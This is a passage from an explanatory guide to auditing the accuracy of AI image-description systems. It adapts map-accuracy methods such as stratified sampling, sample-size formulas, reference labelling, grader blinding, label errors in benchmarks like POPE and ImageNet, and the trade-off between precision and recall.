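For hazards alone, the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 250) = 0.031, and the margin is about ±6 points. If the auditor had drawn 1,000 claims at random from the whole list, only about 20 would have been hazard warnings. The margin for hazards would then have been about ±21 points, too wide to distinguish a system whose warnings are usually wrong from one whose warnings are usually right. Getting 250 hazard warnings that way would have taken about 12,500 checks. (The formulas assume that the sample is a small part of each group. Because the auditor checked an eighth of all the hazard warnings, a correction would narrow the ±6.1 points to ±5.7.)

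The equal split made the estimate of overall precision less exact, to within 1.9 points instead of the 1.6 that a simple random sample of 1,000 would have given. Claims about objects received only a quarter of the checks, but they make up most of the population and so account for about 80% of the variance (the square of the standard error) in the overall figure. The next table compares four ways of dividing the same 1,000 checks.

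| Allocation | Objects | Attributes | Counts and text | Hazards | Margin overall | Margin for hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | ±1.90 | ±6 |
| Proportional | 700 | 200 | 80 | 20 | ±1.55 | ±21 |
| Neyman | 574 | 251 | 134 | 41 | ±1.48 | ±15 |
| Compromise | 450 | 200 | 150 | 200 | ±1.61 | ±7 |

*Neyman allocation* gives the smallest margin for one overall figure. It assigns checks to each group in proportion to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), so larger groups and groups with a more even mix of right and wrong claims get more. But it does little to narrow the margin for hazards. Tyukavina and colleagues repeat Stehman's suggestion to try several allocations between the proportional and the optimal one and compare the standard errors. The last row is a similar compromise, though it gives hazards more checks than either of those allocations would. Its margin matches that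 of a simple random sample for the overall figure and is close to that of the equal split for hazards.

An auditor can build strata only from facts known about every unit before grading, such as the type of claim. Whether the system missed a hazard isn't known until grading. To estimate omissions, the auditor has to sample images instead of claims, and the misses may be scattered thinly through thousands of ordinary images. If each sampled image represents 280 others, finding one more or one fewer missed hazard will change the estimate a lot. Mapmakers reduce this problem by putting the pixels just outside each mapped patch, where most omissions occur, in a separate stratum. An auditor could similarly make a stratum of images in which an inexpensive detector suspects a hazard but the system mentioned none.

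### How many claims to check

For a simple random sample, or for one stratum, the usual formula for the sample size is

n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected precision, d is the margin the auditor can accept, and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. In Stehman and Foody's example, p is 0.80 and d is 0.05, so n is 246. The worst case is p = 0.50, which requires 384 checks for the same margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

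The formula does not include the population size, so 246 checks are as informative about 100 million claims as about 100,000, as long as the sample is a small part of the population. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore warn against setting the sample size as a percentage of the population.

Since p is a guess, the planned margin is only a forecast. Stehman and Foody suggest judging the sample afterwards by asking whether a user would think differently of the map at the two ends of the interval. If the interval for cropland runs from 78% to 85%, many users would treat the map the same way at either end, but few would if it ran from 60% to 85%. For a system that reads scans, the hospital could decide in advance what precision it requires and keep checking claims until the whole interval lies above or below that figure. But stopping the first time this happens would give a lucky early result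 too much influence, so the hospital should also decide in advance when it will calculate the interval, and use a method that allows for repeated looks.

A common rule of thumb is at least 50 checks per stratum. With 50 checks, the margin of error is about ±14 points if precision is 60% and ±8 points if it is 90%. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend 75 to 150 checks when the precision of each class is the priority.

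The usual formula fails when graders find no errors, because p(1 − p) is then zero and so is the calculated margin. The auditor can instead set an upper limit at the error rate that would produce n correct claims in a row only 5% of the time. If the true error rate is e, the chance of such a run is (1 − e)ⁿ, which equals 5% when e is roughly 3/n. After 100 checks without an error, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks without an error. Tyukavina and colleagues quote somewhat lower limits from another method, 2.3% for 100 checks and 4.5% for 50, so 3/n is more cautious.

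### Several claims about one image

The margins above are for claims drawn individually, and they hold even when errors in different claims are related. If the auditor instead draws images and checks several claims about each, the margin is usually wider, because claims about the same image tend to go wrong together. A system that mistakes a kitchen for a laboratory, for instance, may describe everything in it accordingly. The *intracluster correlation*, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if claims about the same image are no more alike than claims about different images, and 1 if all the claims about an image are right or wrong together. When the auditor checks m claims per image, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

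1 + (m − 1)ρ

With eight claims per image and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. A thousand claims from 125 images then give about the same precision as 588 claims from separate images. The margin of error is 1.3 times (the square root of 1.7) as wide as it would be if all thousand claims came from separate images.

Clustering can still save time. Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes to study a scan and one more minute for each claim about it. Checking eight claims on each of 125 scans takes 27 hours. Checking one claim on each of 588 scans gives the same precision but takes 59 hours. If the correlation were 0.5, the factor would be 4.5, and the thousand clustered claims would give only as much precision as 222 claims on separate scans, which the radiologist could check in 22 hours. An auditor can estimate the correlation from a small pilot or an earlier audit before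 deciding whether to cluster.

The rule of 3/n is also less reliable when many claims come from the same image, because 300 correct claims about 10 images are much weaker evidence than 300 correct claims about 300 images.

Two-stage sampling also changes the weights. Suppose the auditor draws one image in 20 and then checks two claims from each description. A claim in a description with five claims has a 1/20 × 2/5, or 1 in 50, chance of being checked. In a description with 20 claims, the chance is 1/20 × 2/20, or 1 in 200. Without weights of 50 and 200, claims from short descriptions would count too much, and the estimated error rate would be too low if long descriptions have a higher proportion of wrong claims. The simplest way to get the margin of error right is to base it on how much the results vary between images, not between claims.

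### Strata built from the system's own output

An auditor can also group claims into strata by how confident the system was, or by whether an error detector flagged them. This doesn't bias the results, even though the system under test helps determine the strata, because they affect only how many claims the auditor draws from each group. The auditor still picks claims at random within each group. Mapmakers routinely use the map they are checking to define the strata, and Stehman and Foody confirm that this introduces no bias.

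*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that stratified sampling produces an unbiased estimate however the strata are formed. If the auditor draws m claims at random from a stratum of N, each claim has the same chance, m/N, of selection, so the sample's average is an unbiased estimate of the stratum's average. Weighting these averages by stratum size then gives an unbiased estimate for the population. The proof requires at least one check in every stratum, and the auditor must fix the strata and the number of checks before seeing the grades.

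Suppose an error detector flags 10,000 of 100,000 claims. If 40% of the flagged claims and 2% of the others are wrong, the true error rate is 5.8%. A simple random sample of 1,000 claims would estimate this rate to within 1.4 points. Checking 280 flagged claims and 720 others, which is the Neyman allocation, would reduce the margin to 1.1 points. If the detector were useless and both groups had an error rate of 5.8%, the same split would give a margin of 1.6 points. A bad detector therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

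Trusting the detector too much can be worse. If the auditor assumed that unflagged claims were almost always right and spent only 100 checks on them, the margin would be 2.5 points even with the good detector. Unflagged claims are 90% of the population, so a small error rate among them matters, and 100 checks cannot measure it well.

In the same example, counting the detector's flags would give an error rate of 10% instead of 5.8%, so a detector's output is not an accuracy assessment. Likewise, a system whose stated confidence averages 97% may be right 97% of the time or 80% of the time, and only an audit against reference labels can establish which. Confidence is still useful for stratifying if it is lower, on the whole, for the claims that are wrong, even when the figures themselves are inaccurate.

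### Letting automatic scores guide the sample

Several research groups in 2026 measured how much such scores can reduce the labelling needed. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used datasets that people had already labelled completely. They hid the labels, revealed only those that each sampling method selected, and compared the estimates with the true figures. One dataset, which closely resembles an audit of supported claims, contains the answers of 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions. Each answer has a human judgement of whether the cited evidence supports it and an automatic score for the same thing.

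They sorted each system's answers into ten strata by score and sampled 250 for labeling, drawing from each stratum in proportion to its size. For most of the 19 systems, sampling without the scores gave 1.5 to 3 times the *mean squared error*, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth. Halving the number of labels would roughly double this error. The gain was smaller on three datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers, where ignoring the scores raised the error by 7% to 62%. Using the same scores again to correct the final estimate added little.

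Liu, Liu and colleagues reported smaller gains. They had a small model answer every test question ten times and grouped the questions by how much the meanings of its answers varied. They then checked more of the larger model's answers from the groups where they expected its results to vary most. On MMBench, a set of questions about images, 68 checked answers gave the same precision as 80 chosen at random, or 15% fewer. Three text-only tests needed 22% to 28% fewer. All four tests have answers that a program can match to a fixed key, so these reductions may not carry over to free-form descriptions.

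Giving some score strata more labels than others is riskier than stratifying by score alone. Liu, Zou and colleagues also tried giving more labels to the strata where the scores were least certain. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the rule cut the top stratum from 25 labels to five because almost all its scores were close to 1, which implied that people would judge nearly all of those answers supported. People judged only 77% of those answers supported. The rule did better in 20 of 27 tests when the researchers first made the scores less extreme. Liu, Liu and colleagues limited this risk by adding a large constant to their estimate of each stratum's variability, so their formula samples the most uncertain stratum at most about 1.7 times as densely as the most certain one.

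Other methods give each item its own chance of being selected instead of using strata. A claim that looks doubtful from its score might have a 50% chance and count as two claims if selected, while one that looks safe might have a 1% chance and count as 100. Many of these methods decide on each item separately, so the number of labels varies from run to run. One that Liu, Zou and colleagues tested exceeded its labeling budget in about 48% of runs. It had a lower error than the same method without selective sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but a lower error than simple score strata for only four.

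Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, solve the budget problem with a method from survey statistics that keeps the chosen probabilities but always selects exactly the planned number of items. In four analyses of survey and protein data, its confidence intervals were 11% to 41% narrower than those from simple random sampling, but in one analysis they contained the true value only 86% of the time instead of the intended 90%. Skalnes and Oberst also tested the method with a deliberately distorted predictor, which put approval of Donald Trump in a survey at 65% when it was really 30%. The typical error was 86% higher than with simple random sampling. The weights still prevented bias, but a few claims with low inclusion probabilities and large weights can make an estimate very unstable.

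A pilot sample seems a safer guide than a score, and Tyukavina and colleagues suggest starting with about 50 units per stratum to plan the rest. However, pooling the pilot with the main sample afterwards can bias the estimates. A stratum that happens to show no errors in the pilot gets few further checks, so the pilot result keeps a large influence, while a stratum that happens to show too many errors gets many more checks, which dilute the pilot result. When Liu, Zou and colleagues let pilot results set the later quotas and then pooled all the labels, the estimates were off by up to 1.8 points on average, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 75% to 91% of the time. One remedy is to count each pilot claim only as itself and use the second sample to estimate the rest. This removes the bias but uses the labels less efficiently. An auditor with results from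 a similar earlier audit can avoid the problem by planning from those instead.

For a team without such results, Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend dividing the claims into five to ten strata by score, checking claims from each stratum in proportion to its size, and taking a weighted average of the human labels. A team that can check fewer claims should use fewer strata. In one of their tests, 100 labels spread over 40 strata left 30 of the strata with only two labels each, too few for a reliable margin of error. This procedure produces a single overall figure, so an auditor who also needs to report on hazards should first set aside enough checks for them and then use score strata within each type of claim.

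## Establishing what the input really shows

The response design sets out who decides whether each sampled claim is right, what evidence they use, which rules they follow and how they settle disputes. Checking more claims cannot make up for poor reference labels. According to Tyukavina and colleagues, 100 labels that are 99% accurate give a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 labels that are 95% accurate.

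### Better evidence or a better procedure

An auditor can make reference labels more accurate than the output under test by using better data than the AI system was given. Mapmakers do this when they check a map by visiting the place or looking at sharper imagery than the map was made from. An auditor of AI claims might obtain the original of a compressed photograph, or a reading from a calibrated instrument next to the gauge in the picture. This evidence should date from the same time as the input, since a field visit in October may find bare soil where the satellite recorded a crop in June.

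The other way is to examine the same data more carefully, for example by enlarging the image and having several people compare their interpretations. Stehman and Foody accept this for maps of land change, where the satellite archive is often the only record of what the land used to look like.

Tyukavina and colleagues also want every sampled unit to have the same kind of evidence and the same labelling procedure where possible. If sharper originals exist for only half the photographs, graders will catch more errors in that half, and the auditor has to disclose the difference.

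### Checking against the input or against the world

Better data can also change the question from what the input shows to what is actually true, as the station's records did for the claim about the stopped clock. Suppose an AI system receives an X-ray of a wrist and reports that the wrist is not broken. Three radiologists study the X-ray and see no break either, but a CT scan the next day shows a hairline fracture. The claim is wrong about the wrist, even though it matches what the X-ray shows.

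A hospital that plans to send patients home based on an AI system's X-ray readings needs to know how often the system is wrong about the patient's wrist. A developer who wants to improve those readings needs to know how often the system is wrong about what the X-ray shows, because no reader could find a fracture that isn't visible on it. An auditor who can afford CT scans can record whether each claim is correct about the wrist and whether it is correct about the X-ray, which separates mistakes in reading the X-ray from the limits of X-rays.

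Auditors can accidentally mix up the two questions. Software often shrinks a photograph before passing it to a model, so a number plate that graders can read in the original may be a blur in the copy the model received. Graders who are checking whether the input supports a claim should therefore see the smaller copy.

### Keeping graders blind

People who are shown a suggested answer tend to accept it. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this while relabelling four image collections. They showed at least 11 people a suggested class for each outlined object and asked them to name the object. For a smaller set of objects, they also collected answers without the suggestion. For kitchen items in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the suggestion raised the share of people who chose that class by 16.8 percentage points. The increase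 was 4.5 points for COCO's animals, and there was no increase for road scenes in the KITTI collection. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the variation to how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are, so suggestions have the most influence on the objects that most need independent judgement. After a statistical correction, a bias of 7.2 points remained for the kitchen items.

Medical researchers take similar precautions. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the tube between the middle ear and the throat, expert panels diagnosed patients without seeing the results of the tests being assessed, except for one test that clinics already use routinely. That test may look more accurate than it is, because the panels could base their diagnoses on it.

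Stehman and Foody also advise against telling interpreters how the sample was divided. Someone who knows that the sample contains 50 places from each class may unconsciously produce about 50 labels of each. Similarly, graders of AI claims should not know that an error detector flagged half the claims in their batch.

Blinding is harder for claims than for maps, because a grader who reads the claim has already seen the system's answer. The auditor can often turn the claim into a question. For the claim "the nearer boat is red", the grader answers "what colour is the nearer boat?", and someone else compares that answer with the claim. This fails when the question gives away part of the answer, as "what is the man doing?" does if there may be no man. In that case, the auditor can mix in false claims and tell graders that some are false, but not which. The share of false claims that graders accept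 shows how easily a claim misleads them.

### Three levels of independence

Tyukavina and colleagues grade assessments into levels by how independent the assessor is of the producer. The last column of the table applies these levels to AI.

| Level | For a map | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The producer checks the map against part of its own training sample. | The developer tests the system on examples held back from training. |
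| Middle | The producer's organisation labels a separate sample, and the interpreters do not know the map's labels. | The developer's staff label new inputs without seeing the system's answers. |
| Highest | A separate organisation does the same. | An outside organisation does the same. |

Stehman and Foody accept the middle level. They argue that the team behind a map often has the most expertise, resources and incentive to label places well, and that anyone who doubts its impartiality can check the labels if the team publishes the locations. This defence is weaker for a company that sells an AI system, since the company gains from a high score. It fails if the inputs are private, as medical scans usually are, because outsiders cannot check the labels.

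Having separate staff produce the reference labels is not enough if the labels contain the same mistakes as the system's output. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a simulation by Radoux and Bogaert, who created maps with accuracies from 80% to 93% and several sets of reference labels. In each set, half of the errors matched those of one map. That map always ranked first when the maps were scored against that set, even when another map was up to 13 percentage points more accurate.

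In KITTI, for example, the original annotators left many objects unlabelled, partly because they marked some regions as not worth labelling. Penquitt and colleagues labelled everything they could see and found 60% more objects. On the original labels, a detector trained on KITTI scored 78.5 out of 100 for finding objects, and a general-purpose detector scored 29.2. On the fuller labels, the trained detector scored 27.3 and the general-purpose one 39.4. The trained detector had apparently learned to leave out what the annotators left out. An auditor who lets one company's model draft the reference labels risks favouring that company's other models in the same way.

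### How often careful people disagree

Even experts label the same image differently. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a study by Powell and colleagues in which expert interpreters of aerial or satellite imagery disagreed on about 30% of cases. In a later study by Pengra and colleagues, interpreters agreed on 88% of cases overall, but agreement ranged from 94% for water to 46% for disturbed land. An overall agreement figure can therefore hide a class whose reference labels are barely usable.

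Everyday photographs can also be hard to label correctly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared two projects in which people had relabelled the same 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. For 86% of the images, the projects agreed on whether the original label was right. One project judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong, and the other judged 15.7% wrong.

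If two interpreters disagree on 30% of cases and each case has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong every time they disagree. Their error rates therefore average at least 15%, and more if they also make some of the same mistakes. Neither interpreter alone could measure the accuracy of a system that is wrong 10% of the time.

The simplest way to settle disagreements over labels is a majority vote. Tyukavina and colleagues cite work by McRoberts and colleagues in which majority labels gave more biased estimates when there were fewer interpreters and when interpreters often made the same mistakes. Many mapmakers prefer consensus, in which interpreters label every case independently and then discuss the ones they disagree on. A third person can also decide, as in *VIGIL* (2026), a dataset of errors in AI-generated images.

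Labels settled by discussion can be inconsistent. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainee radiologists graded knee X-rays independently and then met to resolve their differences. Images that had received identical sets of independent grades could end up with different final grades. An auditor should therefore keep the labels from before the discussion and publish how many of them changed.

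### What a detector's suggestions do to annotators

Many annotators start from boxes that a detector has already drawn. *AgroGround* (Alshehhi, Han and Anwer, 2026) tested how much this affects the result. Its benchmark has 1,478 photographs of plants, about a third of them healthy. One annotator boxed every diseased spot, pest or other target, starting from the detector's suggestions, and drew 63% of the final boxes from scratch. A second annotator, who did not see the first annotator's boxes, then labelled 500 of the images, a random half with the detector's suggestions and the rest without.

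Alshehhi and colleagues counted two boxes as the same if their overlap was at least half of the total area they covered together. On the 400 images with a target, agreement had an F1 score of 0.789, a measure that combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.797 with suggestions and 0.781 without. This difference is well within the margin of error, so the suggestions contributed little to the agreement.

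However, the first annotator had seen suggestions for every image, which may have influenced their boxes. On the images that the second annotator labelled unaided, the detector scored 0.348 against the first annotator's boxes and 0.309 against the second's. Qwen3-VL-2B, a general model with no training on the detector's boxes, scored 0.218 against the first annotator's and 0.257 against the second's. Chance could explain some of this in 200 images, but it is what one would expect if the first annotator's boxes were biased towards the detector's. In ten of eleven comparisons, the same model scored higher whichever annotator's boxes were used.

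Clearer instructions also helped. Agreement was only 0.755 at first, but it rose after Alshehhi and colleagues specified when to box individual spots and when to box the whole leaf, and the second annotator redid the unaided half.

The two annotators agreed on whether a target was present in 497 of the 500 images, but this figure means little because the second annotator's instructions named the target and said which plants were healthy. A plant pathologist later judged 300 of the benchmark's images, each shown with a name that might be right or wrong, and agreed with the benchmark on only 83%. The pathologist accepted 18 of 99 wrong names. Some diseases may be impossible to tell apart in a photograph, but the 83% is still a better guide to how reliable the benchmark's names are.

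### Label errors that favour one answer

POPE is a widely used test of whether models report objects that aren't there. It asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. Its three versions share the same "yes" questions but choose the absent objects differently. The answers it counts as correct come from COCO's labels. To check them, Neuhaus and Hein (*RePOPE*, 2025) had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

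| Original answer | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No (all versions) | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| No (random objects) | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No (common objects) | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No (objects that often appear with those in the picture) | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" answers involved a similar or related object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" answers involved objects that were easy to miss, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases included a teddy bear, which might or might not count as a bear in COCO.

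Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models by F1. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 26B model had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the 78B model to 44%. The more cautious 78B model was at a disadvantage under the original labels, because a correct "no" to a question about a motorcycle, for example, was marked wrong if COCO had labelled a scooter as one. That model had 254 missed objects under the original labels but only 78 after the corrections. Small changes in score could also reorder the ranking, because the top 12 models had originally been within 1.4 points of each other.

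Errors spread evenly over both answers would have done less harm to the ranking, though they would still have distorted each model's own score. For example, two models might differ only on doubtful questions, with one always answering "yes" and the other always answering "no". If nine "yes" labels and nine "no" labels are wrong, each model gains nine undeserved points and loses nine deserved ones, so the comparison is still fair. If only the nine "yes" labels are wrong, the first model gains nine undeserved points and the second loses nine deserved ones.

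As in POPE, "yes" labels are wrong more often than "no" labels in another test for invented objects. An audit reported in *PVFH-Bench* (2026) found that 4.7% of that test's "present" labels were invalid, compared with 0.9% of its "absent" labels.

COCO's labels have a different fault when the task is counting. Penquitt and colleagues found 40% more objects in its photographs than the original annotators recorded, partly because Penquitt's team labelled members of groups separately. Most of the missing objects were small. If the labels miss a fifth person in the background, the answer to "is there a person?" stays the same, but a correct count of five is marked wrong. An auditor who uses existing labels therefore has to check them separately for each type of claim.

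### Cases that nobody can decide

Neuhaus and Hein dropped ambiguous questions, a common choice that limits the new scores to clear cases. They removed about 9% of the questions, mostly ones with the answer "yes", so the share of "yes" questions fell from 50% to 43%. Alshehhi and colleagues likewise excluded photographs in which the annotator could not verify the target, although farmers will send in such photographs too.

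The effect was much larger in the knee study. Baltay and colleagues had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 X-rays, with and without help from an AI model. According to the public archive that supplied the images, half of them showed arthritis. The panel put 23 of the 50 in an indeterminate grade between healthy and arthritic. With those excluded, 21 of the remaining 27 showed arthritis, so anyone who always answered "arthritis" would have been right 78% of the time. The students also scored 78% without the AI's help.

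The AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the archive's labels. Their accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% when measured against the panel's labels for the 27 clear images, a gain that could be due to chance. The gain was also not significant when Baltay and colleagues counted all 23 unclear images as healthy, or all as arthritic. They point out that a model trained on the archive's labels would repeat the archive's errors, so students who followed it would be marked correct for making the same errors. But 27 images are weaker evidence than 50, and the panel members often disagreed, so the study does not establish which labels are closer to the truth.

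Tyukavina and colleagues advise against excluding uncertain cases. An auditor can instead count them all as right, then all as wrong, and publish both results. Guo did this for a group of ImageNet photographs in which 61% of the labels were wrong. Only 3% of the group was undecided, so the range was just 60% to 63%. In the corrected POPE test, 9% of the questions were dropped. Including them could move a model's accuracy by up to nine points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the 17 models.

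An auditor can also keep annotators' disagreement in the label. Penquitt and colleagues recorded the share of annotators who chose each class and asked 11 more people about the ambiguous objects. If seven of 11 people see a bus and four see a van, "bus" is a better-supported answer than "van". The auditor can report claims about ambiguous objects separately.

Sometimes the image is clear but the question is ambiguous. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars. The models gave a single answer at least 95% of the time. The auditor should keep these cases and record in the reference label that there are several cars, along with their colours.

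### Systems that read better than their checkers

As systems improve, more of their apparent errors turn out to be errors in the labels. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 photographs and found 1,892 where no classifier's answer matched the label. Among those that relabelling could settle, the original label was wrong in 61%, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. Only 11% were hard cases, in which the photograph showed one correctly labelled object and every classifier got it wrong.

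Mistakes in the labels need not change a model's overall score much. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that an earlier model could not classify, and Guo found that 32% of those taken from ImageNet had no correct answer on the test's list. Scoring models against the relabelled classes changed the best one's accuracy by only about one point. But anyone who studied the models' individual "errors" to learn which images are difficult for them would often be studying mistakes in the labels.

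To correct grading mistakes, experts should review every claim that the graders failed and a random sample of those they passed, mixed together so that the experts cannot tell which is which. Reviewing only the failed claims can lower the measured error rate but never raise it. Suppose graders fail 80 of 1,000 claims and experts overturn 50 of those verdicts, so the measured error rate drops from 8% to 3%. If the graders also wrongly passed 37 of the other 920 claims, which the experts did not review, the true rate is 6.7%.

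Experts may still be unable to detect what the system detects in an input, and the auditor then needs evidence that the system did not have. Medicine often faces this problem. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) notes that most conditions have no single error-free test. In *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, researchers followed patients who had fainted for a year. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the first doctor, a research doctor and the follow-up all pointed to it with high certainty. Three outside specialists reviewed all the other cases and met to discuss those they disagreed on. An auditor of a system that reads machine vibrations could similarly wait until a mechanic opens the machine.

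When waiting is impractical, the auditor can create inputs whose content is known, for example by arranging objects on a table before photographing them. The resulting error rate applies to arranged tables, not to the photographs users send. Tyukavina and colleagues also mention *latent class analysis*, which estimates the error rates of several imperfect graders from how often they agree, without assuming that any of them is always correct. Its results depend on assumptions about whether the graders tend to make the same mistakes.

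If none of these is possible, the auditor can report how often the system agrees with each expert and how often the experts agree with one another. If a system agrees with radiologists as often as they agree with one another, it may be more accurate than they are, equally accurate, or prone to the same mistakes. The auditor cannot find out which by collecting more labels from the same radiologists.

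## Overall accuracy and accuracy by type of claim

An auditor who has good labels for a well-drawn sample can easily calculate one overall accuracy figure and use it to predict how many of next month's claims will be wrong. But this figure is a poor measure of how reliable a particular kind of claim is, because it mostly reflects common claims, and the claims that matter most are often rare.

### High overall accuracy with a class that is mostly wrong

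The US Forest Service uses satellite images to map changes in vegetation each year. The maps label each pixel as stable, gaining vegetation, losing it fast (as in a fire or hurricane) or losing it slowly (as when beetles kill a forest over several years). *Coincident maps of changing land cover, land use, and forest condition* (Housman, Healey and colleagues, 2026) reported the accuracy of these maps for several regions. The table leaves out the gains.

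| | 48 adjoining states | Southeast Alaska | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 99% | 87% |
| Stable: precision / recall | 96% / 97% | 99% / 99% | 94% / 92% |
| Slow loss: precision / recall | 23% / 19% | 20% / 12% | 20% / 22% |
| Fast loss: precision / recall | 45% / 47% | 47% / 36% | 12% / 6% |

In the 48 states, more than three-quarters of what is mapped as slow loss is not slow loss, and the map misses about four-fifths of the real slow loss. Housman and colleagues call the overall accuracy figure "deceivingly high". The figures for each class may also overstate the map's accuracy, because they come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the program on nine-tenths of the reference points and tests it on the rest.

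Overall accuracy is the average recall across classes, weighted by how common each class is. If slow loss covered 1% of the land, a perfect method of finding it would raise overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Southeast Alaska has the highest overall accuracy because almost all of its land is stable, not because the map is better at finding losses there.

High accuracy on easy cases can also hide errors on hard ones within a class. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a comparison of several global maps of surface water, all of which scored between 98% and 100% overall because most places are clearly land or clearly water. In places where mistakes were likely, mainly shorelines, lakes and river banks, the maps scored between 74% and 89%, and clear differences between them appeared only there.

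Overall accuracy also depends on how detailed the classes are. The Forest Service's land-cover map of the 48 contiguous states is 96% accurate when it only separates vegetated from bare land, 79% accurate with six classes, and 67% accurate at the finest level, which includes mixtures such as grass with trees. Similarly, an AI system that reports "a vehicle" will be right more often than one that reports "a white delivery van", even if both recognise vehicles equally well.

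AI systems' error rates differ widely between types of question. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) put 10,000 questions from six existing tests to eight small open models and used GPT-4 to mark the answers. Averaged over the models, the error rate was 6.9% for reading text, 7.1% for recognising attributes, 21.2% for questions about knowledge and identity, and 46.9% for questions about video and the order of events. The error rate across all questions was roughly 10% because few of them were about video, so it greatly understates the error rate for video questions. GPT-4's marks matched the consensus of three people on 97% of 200 sampled answers, so grading mistakes cannot explain the 40-point gap between text and video questions. Many of the questions were written to trip models up, and larger models may have different weak spots, so these rates are a poor guide to how often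 a current system makes mistakes in ordinary use.

### Who needs precision and who needs recall

A person who has to act on a claim needs to know its precision. Tyukavina and colleagues give the example of officials who send police to stop illegal logging. Each false report means a wasted trip, so the officials are better off with a cautious map that shows less deforestation than there is but is usually right about what it shows. A statistician estimating the total area of deforestation is better off with a map that misses little, even if it contains more false reports. The statistician uses the map only to decide where to sample most densely, and the sample will reveal false reports, but deforestation that the map misses can make the estimate much less certain.

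Users of AI systems differ in the same way. A guard who has to walk to the fence after every report of an intruder cares about precision. A blind pedestrian cares more about recall for steps and open manholes, because stopping for an imaginary step takes a few seconds, while missing a real one can cause a fall.

Developers can often trade precision for recall, or the reverse. The Forest Service's program gives every pixel a score for each kind of change, and the map shows a change only if the score passes a threshold chosen to balance the two. Housman and colleagues also publish the raw scores, so a user who needs to avoid missing fast losses can set a lower threshold and accept more false detections. A system that writes descriptions has no such threshold, but telling it to mention anything that might be a hazard can have a similar effect. Precision measured with one prompt and recall measured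 with another therefore don't together describe the system's performance under either prompt.

### Measuring what the system left out

Checking a system's claims measures only precision, no matter how many claims are checked. To measure recall, the auditor needs an inventory, which is a list of what the inputs contain, made by people who have not seen the system's output.

COCO's labels are an inventory of this kind. Its annotators looked for the same 80 categories of object in every photograph, so a category without a label should be absent, although later relabelling showed that they missed many objects. The fixed list makes the job possible. People asked to write down everything in a street will stop at different points, but they can check a photograph for bollards, then steps, then parked bicycles.

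Suppose an auditor wants to know the recall of a system that describes obstacles on the pavement. The auditor draws photographs at random, including those where the system mentioned no obstacle, and decides which kinds and sizes of obstacle count. Two people then search every photograph separately. One lists 80 obstacles and the other 75, and 60 obstacles are on both lists, so the combined list has 95.

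The overlap can also be used to estimate how many obstacles both people missed. The second person found 60 of the first person's 80, or 75%. If that person found 75% of all the obstacles, there must be about 100, and the inventory is missing about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from two rounds of trapping. The real number is probably higher, because an obstacle that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other.

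The system mentioned 76 of the 95 obstacles in the inventory, a recall of 80%. Grading its claims also turned up four real obstacles that neither person had listed. The auditor should still calculate recall from the original inventory and treat the extra finds as a sign of how incomplete it is. Adding them would inflate recall, because it would count unlisted obstacles that the system found but none that it missed. Here recall would rise only slightly, to 80 out of 99, or 81%, but the error would be much larger with a careless inventory. If people had listed only 50 obstacles, of which the system mentioned 40, and its claims had supplied another 30, recall would rise from 80% to 88%.

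A low recall can mean that the system failed to recognise things or that it recognised them but left them out of its descriptions. To find out which, the auditor can ask the system directly about each missed obstacle and mix in questions about obstacles that aren't there. If the system answers correctly, a better prompt may solve the problem. The auditor should still publish the recall for the descriptions that users receive.

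When the sample size is fixed, there is also a trade-off between estimating precision well and estimating recall well. Wickham, Stehman and colleagues (2023), in *Thematic accuracy assessment of the NLCD 2019 land cover*, checked 3,245 pixels of the US national land-cover map. To get reliable estimates of precision for rare classes, they sampled heavily in the roughly 3% of the map that showed a change between 2016 and 2019. A better estimate of recall would have needed many more pixels from the other 97%, where most omissions lie. They conclude that only a larger total sample could have served both purposes.

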